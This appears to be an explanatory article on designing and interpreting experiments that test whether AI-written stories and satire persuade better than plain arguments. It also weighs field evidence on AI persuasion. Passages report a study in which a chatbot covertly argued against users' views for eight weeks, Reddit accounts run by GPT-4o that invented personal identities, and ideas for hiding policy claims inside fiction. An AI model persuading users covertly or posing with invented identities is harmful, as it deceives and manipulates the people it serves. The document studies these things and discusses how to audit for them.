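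The assumed spread of 2 pp is uncertain. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* estimates that the standard deviation of message effects is about 0.4 times the average effect, which is 2 pp for messages that persuade by 5 pp on average. In three studies of political videos, however, the median ratio was about 0.95, which would make the spread nearly 5 pp. In the corrected figures for campaign advertisements, the ratio was about 0.5. If the spread for the charge were 4 pp, even 50 texts per format would give an interval of −4.1 to +0.1 pp.

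The tester can reduce the problem by pairing each story with an argument that makes the same claims. The part of the variation that comes from those claims then cancels out when the tester compares the two texts. The pairs should also cover several issues.

A model can write a new text for every reader, as GPT-4 did in Argyle and co-authors' *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. If those texts were independent, the test would need only about 1,290 readers per format. But stories from the same prompt often share a plot, as the 11,800 small-town stories described earlier did. A thousand versions of Dina's bus journey would show how well that plot persuades, but not how well the model's stories persuade in general. The tester therefore needs different prompts and plots. With a new text for every reader, the tester also can't check each one by hand before people read it.

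The analysis also has to account for differences between texts. A *multilevel model* does this by estimating an effect for each text as well as an average for each format. If 1,270 people each read one of ten stories and the tester treats them as though each had read a different story, the interval will be too narrow.

### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

A non-significant difference between two formats may only mean that the study was too small, so it does not show that they are equally persuasive. *Equivalence tests* check whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. For the charge, the tester would call the story and the argument equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lay between −2 and +2 pp.

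Lakens illustrates this with an invented experiment on tiredness, where a difference in mood of less than half a point is too small to matter. The observed difference is −0.32 points. With 15 people per group, the interval runs from −0.99 to +0.35, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 people per group, it runs from −0.50 to −0.14, so the difference is both statistically significant and too small to matter.

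The usual equivalence test uses a 90% interval, because it consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Using 95% intervals throughout is slightly stricter but lets the tester read every verdict from the same interval. Ignoring variation between texts, these are the numbers of people needed per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 pp:

| True difference between the formats | People per group |
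|---|---|
| 0 pp | 1,700 |
| 0.5 pp | 2,280 |
| 1 pp | 5,090 |

Lakens warns against planning for a true difference of exactly zero when there is good reason to expect a small one. Assuming zero gives the smallest sample, but the study will then be more likely to end inconclusively.

Equivalence on average doesn't imply equivalence in every study. In the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, assuming a standard deviation of 30, the interval for the average difference between models and people is about −1.4 to +2.8 pp, which rules out an average difference of 3 pp. But the researchers attribute about 76% of the variation between results to real differences between studies rather than chance, so models may have done meaningfully better than people in some studies and worse in others.

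Some decisions depend on only one side of the range. A *non-inferiority test* checks whether something is not meaningfully worse than an alternative. If the model's stories are at most 2 pp less persuasive than a professional's, a campaign might use the model because it is cheaper and faster. The tester can conclude this when the whole interval for the model minus the professionals lies above −2 pp. If the two are equally persuasive, the test needs about 1,270 readers per group to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority, plus an allowance for variation between texts. The writers are also a sample, so fifty stories by one novelist would reveal little about novelists in general.

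Showing that the model is *meaningfully better* is harder, because the whole interval must lie above +2 pp. If the true advantage is 2 pp, a study with 1,270 people per group will usually detect it but will almost never show that it exceeds 2 pp. If the true advantage is 4 pp, the same study has an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 2 pp. If it is 3 pp, the study needs about 5,090 people per group for the same chance.

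### Why testing scrutiny takes more people

The test of scrutiny compares two gaps, so it needs four groups, one for each of the strong and weak versions of the argument and the story. At the same 2 pp threshold, each group needs about 2,540 people instead of 1,270, which raises the total from about 2,540 to 10,170. Detecting an interaction of 1 pp would take about 40,700 people.

A bigger difference between the strong and weak reasons greatly reduces the number of people the test needs. The proposed threshold is half the gap for the plain argument. If that gap is 6 pp, the test has to detect a reduction of 3 pp, which takes about 1,130 people per group. If clearer strong and weak versions widen the gap to 12 pp, the threshold becomes 6 pp and each group needs about 280 people. A 12 pp gap is realistic because it is about the average difference between strong and weak arguments in O'Keefe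 and Hoeken's review. The tester can measure the gap in a pilot and then fix the threshold in pp.

Comparisons between issues or kinds of reader are interactions too. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strong warning about political bias seemed to work on four of the six economic topics but had almost no effect on the other two. But with 2,144 participants, the experiment had too few people per topic for any of the differences between topics to be statistically significant. A tester with a similar sample should not conclude that satire works for transport but not for taxes.

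It is also a mistake to call one format better just because its effect is significant and the other's isn't. For example, the story might raise support by 2.5 percentage points (p = 0.04) and the humorous piece by 2.2 (p = 0.07), a difference of only 0.3 percentage points.

### Many comparisons, and a plan made in advance

Comparing three entertaining formats with the argument takes three tests, and any of them could be significant by chance. If none of the formats really differs from the argument and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is about 14%. With four outcomes for each format, it rises to 46%. The actual figures will differ somewhat because the comparisons share an argument group.

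A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of main comparisons. The Holm method is slightly less strict because it applies that level only to the smallest p-value and gradually relaxes it for the rest. Coppock and colleagues used it when they checked whether watching an advertisement affected who finished the survey. Three of the 29 weekly tests were significant before the correction, and none was afterwards.

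The tester could make the three format effects on support for the charge the main results and label everything else exploratory. With 50 texts per format, the simple correction raises the number of readers needed per format from 1,850 to about 2,920. Showing that one format is equivalent to the argument takes about 2,940 without the correction, if the true difference is zero. About 3,000 readers per format is therefore a sensible target for either result. Seven groups of that size would need 21,000 people. If that is too many, dropping a format would be better than running all seven groups with 500 people each.

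The formulas get harder to use when people drop out, texts come in pairs or attitudes cluster at the ends of the scale. The tester can instead simulate thousands of datasets with an assumed effect and spread, run the planned analysis on each, and count how often it gives the correct result. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* describes a version of this method for deciding whether an effect is meaningful or too small to matter.

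To *preregister* a study, researchers publish a dated plan before they see the results. Without one, a tester who hoped that satire would be harmless could raise the threshold to 4 pp after seeing a difference of 3. For this test, the plan should include:

- the thresholds and the main comparisons
- the number of people and texts, and the rule for stopping recruitment
- how the tester will choose the texts and which people, if any, the analysis will exclude
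- the statistical model, including how it handles variation between texts
- which result will lead to which verdict

The tester can still change the plan for a good reason, but has to report the change. For example, DiGiuseppe and Robison had planned to adjust for extra participant characteristics. They found that this made their estimates only slightly more precise, so they left it out and said so.

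### Turning results into verdicts

The table uses the thresholds proposed above. Its 95% intervals are invented and allow for variation between texts. With an assumed strong–weak gap of 6 pp for the plain argument, the threshold for scrutiny is 3 pp. The verdicts apply only if the texts passed their checks and the tester made a serious effort to get the model's best work in every format.

A result can settle a decision without being statistically significant. The interval of −4.2 to +0.2 pp includes zero, so it is unclear whether the story is less persuasive than the argument. But the interval excludes a 2 pp advantage for the story, which is enough to conclude that a test using only arguments has not missed a meaningful extra effect of stories.

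| Comparison | 95% interval (pp) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Entertaining text minus argument | +2.3 to +5.1 | Argument-only tests understate the model's persuasiveness by a meaningful amount |
| Entertaining text minus argument | +0.4 to +3.2 | The entertaining text persuades more, but perhaps too little to matter; collect more data |
| Entertaining text minus argument | −1.5 to +1.3 | The formats are equivalent within 2 pp; argument-only tests are adequate for average persuasion on these issues |
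| Entertaining text minus argument | −4.2 to +0.2 | The entertaining text has no meaningful advantage, but may be less persuasive |
| Entertaining text minus argument | −3.1 to +3.5 | Inconclusive; do not report this as "no difference" |
| Model minus professional writers | +2.2 to +4.8 | The model is meaningfully more persuasive |
| Model minus professional writers | −1.6 to +1.2 | The model could replace the writers without a meaningful loss of persuasion |
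| Model minus professional writers | −3.4 to −0.6 | The writers are more persuasive, but perhaps too little to matter |
| Reduction in the strong–weak gap | +3.2 to +7.4 | Readers respond much less to the quality of the reasons; check recall before concluding that scrutiny fell |
| Reduction in the strong–weak gap | −1.8 to +2.4 | Any fall in scrutiny is smaller than the threshold |
| Format effect, and reduction in the gap | −1.2 to +1.4, and +3.3 to +7.5 | Average persuasion is equivalent, but entertainment helps weak cases relative to strong ones; argument-only tests may miss this |
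| Entertaining text minus its control after a month | +2.1 to +4.9 | A meaningful effect remains |
| Entertaining text minus its control after a month | −0.9 to +1.7 | Any remaining effect is smaller than the threshold |

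## From a laboratory effect to influence on real audiences

In a persuasion experiment, researchers pay people to read a text and ask their opinion minutes later. In ordinary life, someone has to notice Dina's story about the congestion charge, choose it over everything else on the screen and keep reading to the end. They may need to encounter the idea several times before it has a lasting effect, and they will probably also hear from opponents of the charge. In the experiment with John Oliver's show, critical comments below the video made him less persuasive.

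Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and co-authors that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. Models have made the writing very cheap, so much of the remaining cost is presumably getting a message in front of people. A format that people seek out for fun could reduce that cost.

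### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A field experiment from 2026 shows how much of a laboratory effect can disappear in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. They paid $4 for each week in which a person held at least ten conversations. After about four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

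- **Hidden persuasion (1,422 people):** For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the person's view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- **Open persuasion (632 people):** The chatbot behaved normally for eight weeks. The final survey then included one conversation that openly argued against the person's view.
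- **Control (1,106 people):** The chatbot behaved normally, and the conversation in the final survey had no persuasive purpose.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the hidden persuasion corresponds to a net 1 person in 100 switching to the side the chatbot argued, and the open conversation to a net 21 in 100.

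Many people never received the hidden message. The chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never encountered it, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen UBI because everyday conversations often touch on jobs and money. Being in this group raised the share of people who met at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the approximate effect on the people who met one:

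0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity explains just part of the difference. The hidden message was also short. The instructions allowed one or two sentences per conversation, and the sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Repeating such brief remarks did not seem to help. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the first group was no more persuaded.

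The comparison is a little unfair to hidden persuasion, because people gave their opinion straight after the open conversation, while a hidden remark might have been weeks old. About a quarter of people had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among them, the average effect of hidden persuasion was 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 among people with an opening in the previous week. The effect seems to fade within days, although people who discussed money just before the survey may differ from the others. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the open conversation's effect would have lasted.

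Even with this restrained persuasion, people were 0.13 standard deviations more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The open conversation was roughly eleven times as persuasive but about twelve times as noticeable. A company that made its chatbot try harder to persuade people might change more minds, but it would also risk losing more users.

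The effect could also have been larger than in real life because views on UBI are fairly easy to move and the payments encouraged people to use the chatbot. But it could have been smaller because participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The researchers also changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a determined company could train the model to persuade as well.

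### Hiding a claim inside a story

Velez and colleagues tested short asides in conversations about other things. Fiction could work differently, because the plot itself can carry the argument. If someone asks for a story about a nurse on her way to work, the model can make the case for a congestion charge by choosing what delays her and what solves the problem, without adding a sentence that seems out of place. Readers might then be less likely to notice the persuasion, as the extended elaboration likelihood model predicts. But they might also find it odd that the plot focuses so much on traffic policy.

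An experiment could keep the eight-week design but apply the hidden instruction only when people ask for stories or jokes. The final survey would need the same questions about bias and persuasive intent, because the concern about fiction depends on whether it can persuade people without making them suspicious.

Persuasion through fiction may also be harder for outsiders to detect. Velez and colleagues point out that auditors can send a chatbot the same prompts over time and check whether its replies become more political. But auditors can't conclude much from a single story, since an honest writer might also have a congestion charge solve the characters' problem. They would have to collect, say, a hundred stories from prompts that don't mention traffic and compare them with a hundred from an earlier version of the model.

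The more often people ask language models for fiction, the more chances a persuader would have to influence them through it. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, examined 573,453 English-language conversations with ChatGPT models and found that 34% involved a request for fiction. They classified the conversations with a language model and checked 300 by hand. In that sample, 97% of the conversations the model labelled as fiction were labelled correctly, and it missed 6% of the fiction requests.

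The 34% is a share of conversations, not of users, and 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from a free website where people agreed to have their chats published. The site required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test what the models would write. About 27% of the fiction conversations were sexually explicit.

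Even 7.1% would give a hidden persuader more opportunities than the UBI experiment did, where economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different platforms and years. Some of the heaviest users asked for versions of the same story for months, which would expose a small group to a hidden message repeatedly. But users often wrote long, detailed prompts, and almost half of the fiction requests were for fan fiction, which borrows existing characters. A user who has already decided the plot leaves the model little room to bring in a policy such as road pricing. Gupta and colleagues did not measure whether the stories changed anyone's attitudes or whether people shared them.

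### A weaker text with a bigger audience

Entertainment could also matter when nobody hides anything, because more people read it. Velez and colleagues cite research showing that many people avoid political content when they have a choice. Someone who would skip an essay on traffic policy might still read a comic piece about getting a parking ticket while driving.

Suppose 40% of an audience finishes Dina's story, and it moves them by 2 percentage points (pp). Only 5% finishes a plain argument, but it moves them by 7 pp. The average change across the whole audience is the share who finish multiplied by the effect on them:

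story: 0.40 × 2 = 0.80 pp

argument: 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 pp

The story has more than twice the influence of the argument. If attitudes follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 30, the story would move about 1% of the audience across the midpoint, and the argument about 0.5%. Among a million adults, that is roughly 11,000 people for the story and 5,000 for the argument.

In an experiment where everyone has to read to the end, the same story would score 5 percentage points lower than the argument. A tester whose smallest effect of interest is 2 percentage points would conclude that the story had no meaningful advantage. That conclusion would be correct for people who finish both texts, but wrong for this audience.

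However, this calculation relies on guesses. The argument is 3.5 times as persuasive, so the story has more influence overall only if more than 3.5 times as many people finish it. If 5% finish the argument, 17.5% have to finish the story for the two to have equal influence. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Story (pp) | Argument (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.80 | 0.35 |
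| Only 15% finish the story | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Half of those who finish the story already support the charge fully, so they can't move | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Another 25% read only the start of the argument, and move by 2 pp | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| A month later, a quarter of the story's effect remains and 60% of the argument's | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Everyone who finishes the story sends it to one new person, and 40% of those people finish it and do the same | 1.33 | 0.35 |

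The last row counts the extra readers' movement as if it belonged to the original audience. It shows why sharing matters and how easily an optimistic guess about sharing can inflate the result.

The most doubtful assumption is that the effects of 2 and 7 pp apply to people who choose the texts. Testers would normally take those figures from an experiment in which everyone had to read the text, including people who would never have chosen it. People who choose an essay on congestion charging probably follow politics closely, and Velez and colleagues note that such people's attitudes tend to be the hardest to change, so the argument's true effect might be well below 7 pp. People who choose the story may have weaker opinions and move further, or they may be interested only in the plot.

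If opponents write an equally good story against the charge and it reaches the same people, the two effects roughly cancel. Reach therefore helps a side most when its case is easier to turn into entertainment than its opponents' case.

### Dramas made to change behaviour

In *education entertainment*, producers put a message into a drama that people want to follow. Trials of these dramas are the closest thing to a real-world test of persuasive fiction, although humans wrote the dramas and researchers often arrange for people to watch or listen.

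Paluck, in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested a year-long radio soap opera in Rwanda in 2004 and 2005, ten years after the genocide. *Musekeweya*, or *New Dawn*, follows two fictional communities that come into conflict over land and government favours. A boy from one community and a girl from the other fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace. The characters also explain the programme's ideas about what causes violence and how people heal from trauma. According to The Communication Initiative, Paluck randomly assigned communities to listen to either *New Dawn* or a soap opera about health, which served as an active control.

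The drama changed listeners' ideas of what other Rwandans do and ought to do about matters such as marriage between groups, open disagreement and trust. It also changed some of their behaviour, including how they cooperated. But it did little to change their personal beliefs, so a test of those beliefs alone would have missed most of its influence. Anyone testing Dina's story could therefore add a question such as "What share of people in your city support the charge?" and check whether the story changes the answer.

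The result also fits the way the drama made its points. Characters lectured one another about the causes of violence, and listeners' beliefs about those causes hardly changed. The drama used the characters' actions to show what ordinary people like the listeners would do, and listeners' perceptions of this did change. Paluck did not vary the two methods separately, though, so the difference may come from the subjects they covered.

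Rwandans usually listen to the radio in groups, and discussion seems to have been part of how the programme worked. An online experiment in which people read alone leaves out this discussion. Discussion can also weaken a message, and Paluck cites research in which conversations removed the effect of the media's framing of an issue. A tester can include discussion by assigning whole classes or neighbourhoods to a story, but then has to treat each group as the unit of analysis. If neighbours influence one another, twenty neighbourhoods with 50 readers each provide much less information than 1,000 separate readers.

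Paluck found only ten earlier field experiments on whether media reduce or increase prejudice, and all of them used television programmes in classrooms with North American children. There are now more trials of dramas designed to change minds, including those in Rahmani and colleagues' meta-analysis.

These dramas also last far longer than a typical test message. Researchers worked with the World Bank and the MTV Staying Alive Foundation to run a randomised trial in Nigeria of *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about young Africans and HIV. A summary by J-PAL, a network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes a season of eight 22-minute episodes with well-known local actors. The season runs for almost three hours, while a 300-word story takes perhaps a minute and a half to read. The episodes included stories about stigma, corrected myths about how HIV spreads and encouraged viewers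 to get tested.

For AI, the series may be a more important precedent than the single text. A model can write a new episode every day and remember what each reader liked, so it could bring the same people back to the same characters for months. A one-off test of Dina's story would not measure the effect of such repeated exposure.

### The dispute over missing evidence

If models are as persuasive as the experiments suggest, one might expect to see more evidence of it in public life. Hackenburg and colleagues found that leading models persuade better than champion debaters in paid conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts such results but finds little sign of similar influence outside experiments. Part of the evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026:

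- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that and lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points.
- One campaign used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

The text messages show how much reach matters. The long conversations involved about 2 or 3 of every 1,000 people the campaign contacted. If each of them moved by 10 percentage points, the average among everyone contacted would rise by only 0.02 to 0.03 points. But the reply rate isn't purely a measure of persuasion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns use these texts to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

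The election result is much weaker evidence. Candidates, the economy and turnout all affect who wins, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. A polling error of four points would hide an effect as small as the story's 0.8 percentage points. Using AI to make an advertisement is also quite different from having a model hold a conversation or write a gripping story.

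Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, which means they had gained no real audience. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. The operations apparently reached too few people for persuasive skill to matter much.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, offers a best guess that AI persuasion in a broad sense, including building relationships and attracting attention, is between an ordinary person's ability and a typical professional's. This is lower than the experiments alone suggest, because Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible influence than to a few narrow studies. But Linch adds that experiments may underestimate the models, because researchers usually have to be honest with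 participants, while people who misuse AI don't.

Linch's example is an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly had GPT-4o accounts reply to people on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The accounts did better than about 98% of real users. GPT-4o had ranked at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, in which contractors rated written arguments. The Reddit accounts invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. An invented experience is a short piece of fiction that readers take for fact, so it may be more persuasive than a story labelled as fiction. However, the two percentiles measure different things, and the Reddit figure doesn't separate the effect of the invented experiences from that of the arguments. The forum's users had also asked to hear opposing views, so the accounts already had their attention.

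None of these figures shows whether AI-made satire or fiction has influenced a campaign. The $187 million covers AI-generated advertisements in general, humorous or not, and how far an operation spread doesn't show whether it changed attitudes. Similarly, view counts for a popular AI-made comic video show its reach, but many of the people who shared it may already have agreed with it. To measure its influence, a campaign could release the video in randomly chosen towns, then survey people there and in the other towns, whether or not they saw it.

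Both sides of the dispute could be right about different skills. A model may be excellent at persuading people who are already listening but poor at getting anyone to listen. Tests of argument in paid conversations measure only the first skill. Stories and jokes might help with the second, so the dispute matters for tests of entertainment.

### Letting people choose what to read

A *free-choice test* measures reach and persuasion together. Each participant opens a page with the titles of six pieces, such as a football report, a recipe and a piece of celebrity news. They have ten minutes to read anything or nothing, and are paid the same either way. Five of the pieces are the same for everyone. The computer picks the sixth at random from the plain argument for the congestion charge, Dina's story and an unrelated story. A few days later, everyone answers a survey on local issues, including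 the charge.

The tester compares average support across everyone in each group, including people who never opened the sixth text. Comparing only those who opened it would undo the random assignment. The tester can roughly estimate how many people finished the text from their scrolling and time on the page.

This test needs a very large sample, since most people read something else. It takes about 25,000 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.80 and 0.35 pp, assuming a standard deviation of 30 points and a correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later answers. This estimate does not include variation between texts.

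A smaller version of the test separates choosing from reading. Everyone sees one page listing both the story and the argument, and ranks the titles. Among people who rank the story first, a random half get the story and the others get their second choice, as long as it isn't about the charge. The tester does the same with people who rank the argument first, then multiplies each effect by the share of people who made that choice to get the influence on the whole audience. If 40% choose the story, 5% choose the argument and they all finish, this takes about 23,000 people instead of 50,000, and more than half of them only rank the titles. The drawback is that the story and the argument compete for the same readers, which may not happen in real life.

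Both versions can run for several weeks. Releasing new episodes of Dina's story would show whether people come back, and adding an opponent's text to the page for a random half of participants would show how much of the effect remains after a reply. The measured reach will still be too high, because the page offers only six titles and people have far more to choose from on their phones. A news site or reading app could provide more realistic figures by varying the titles its visitors see and surveying a random sample of them later, with their consent.
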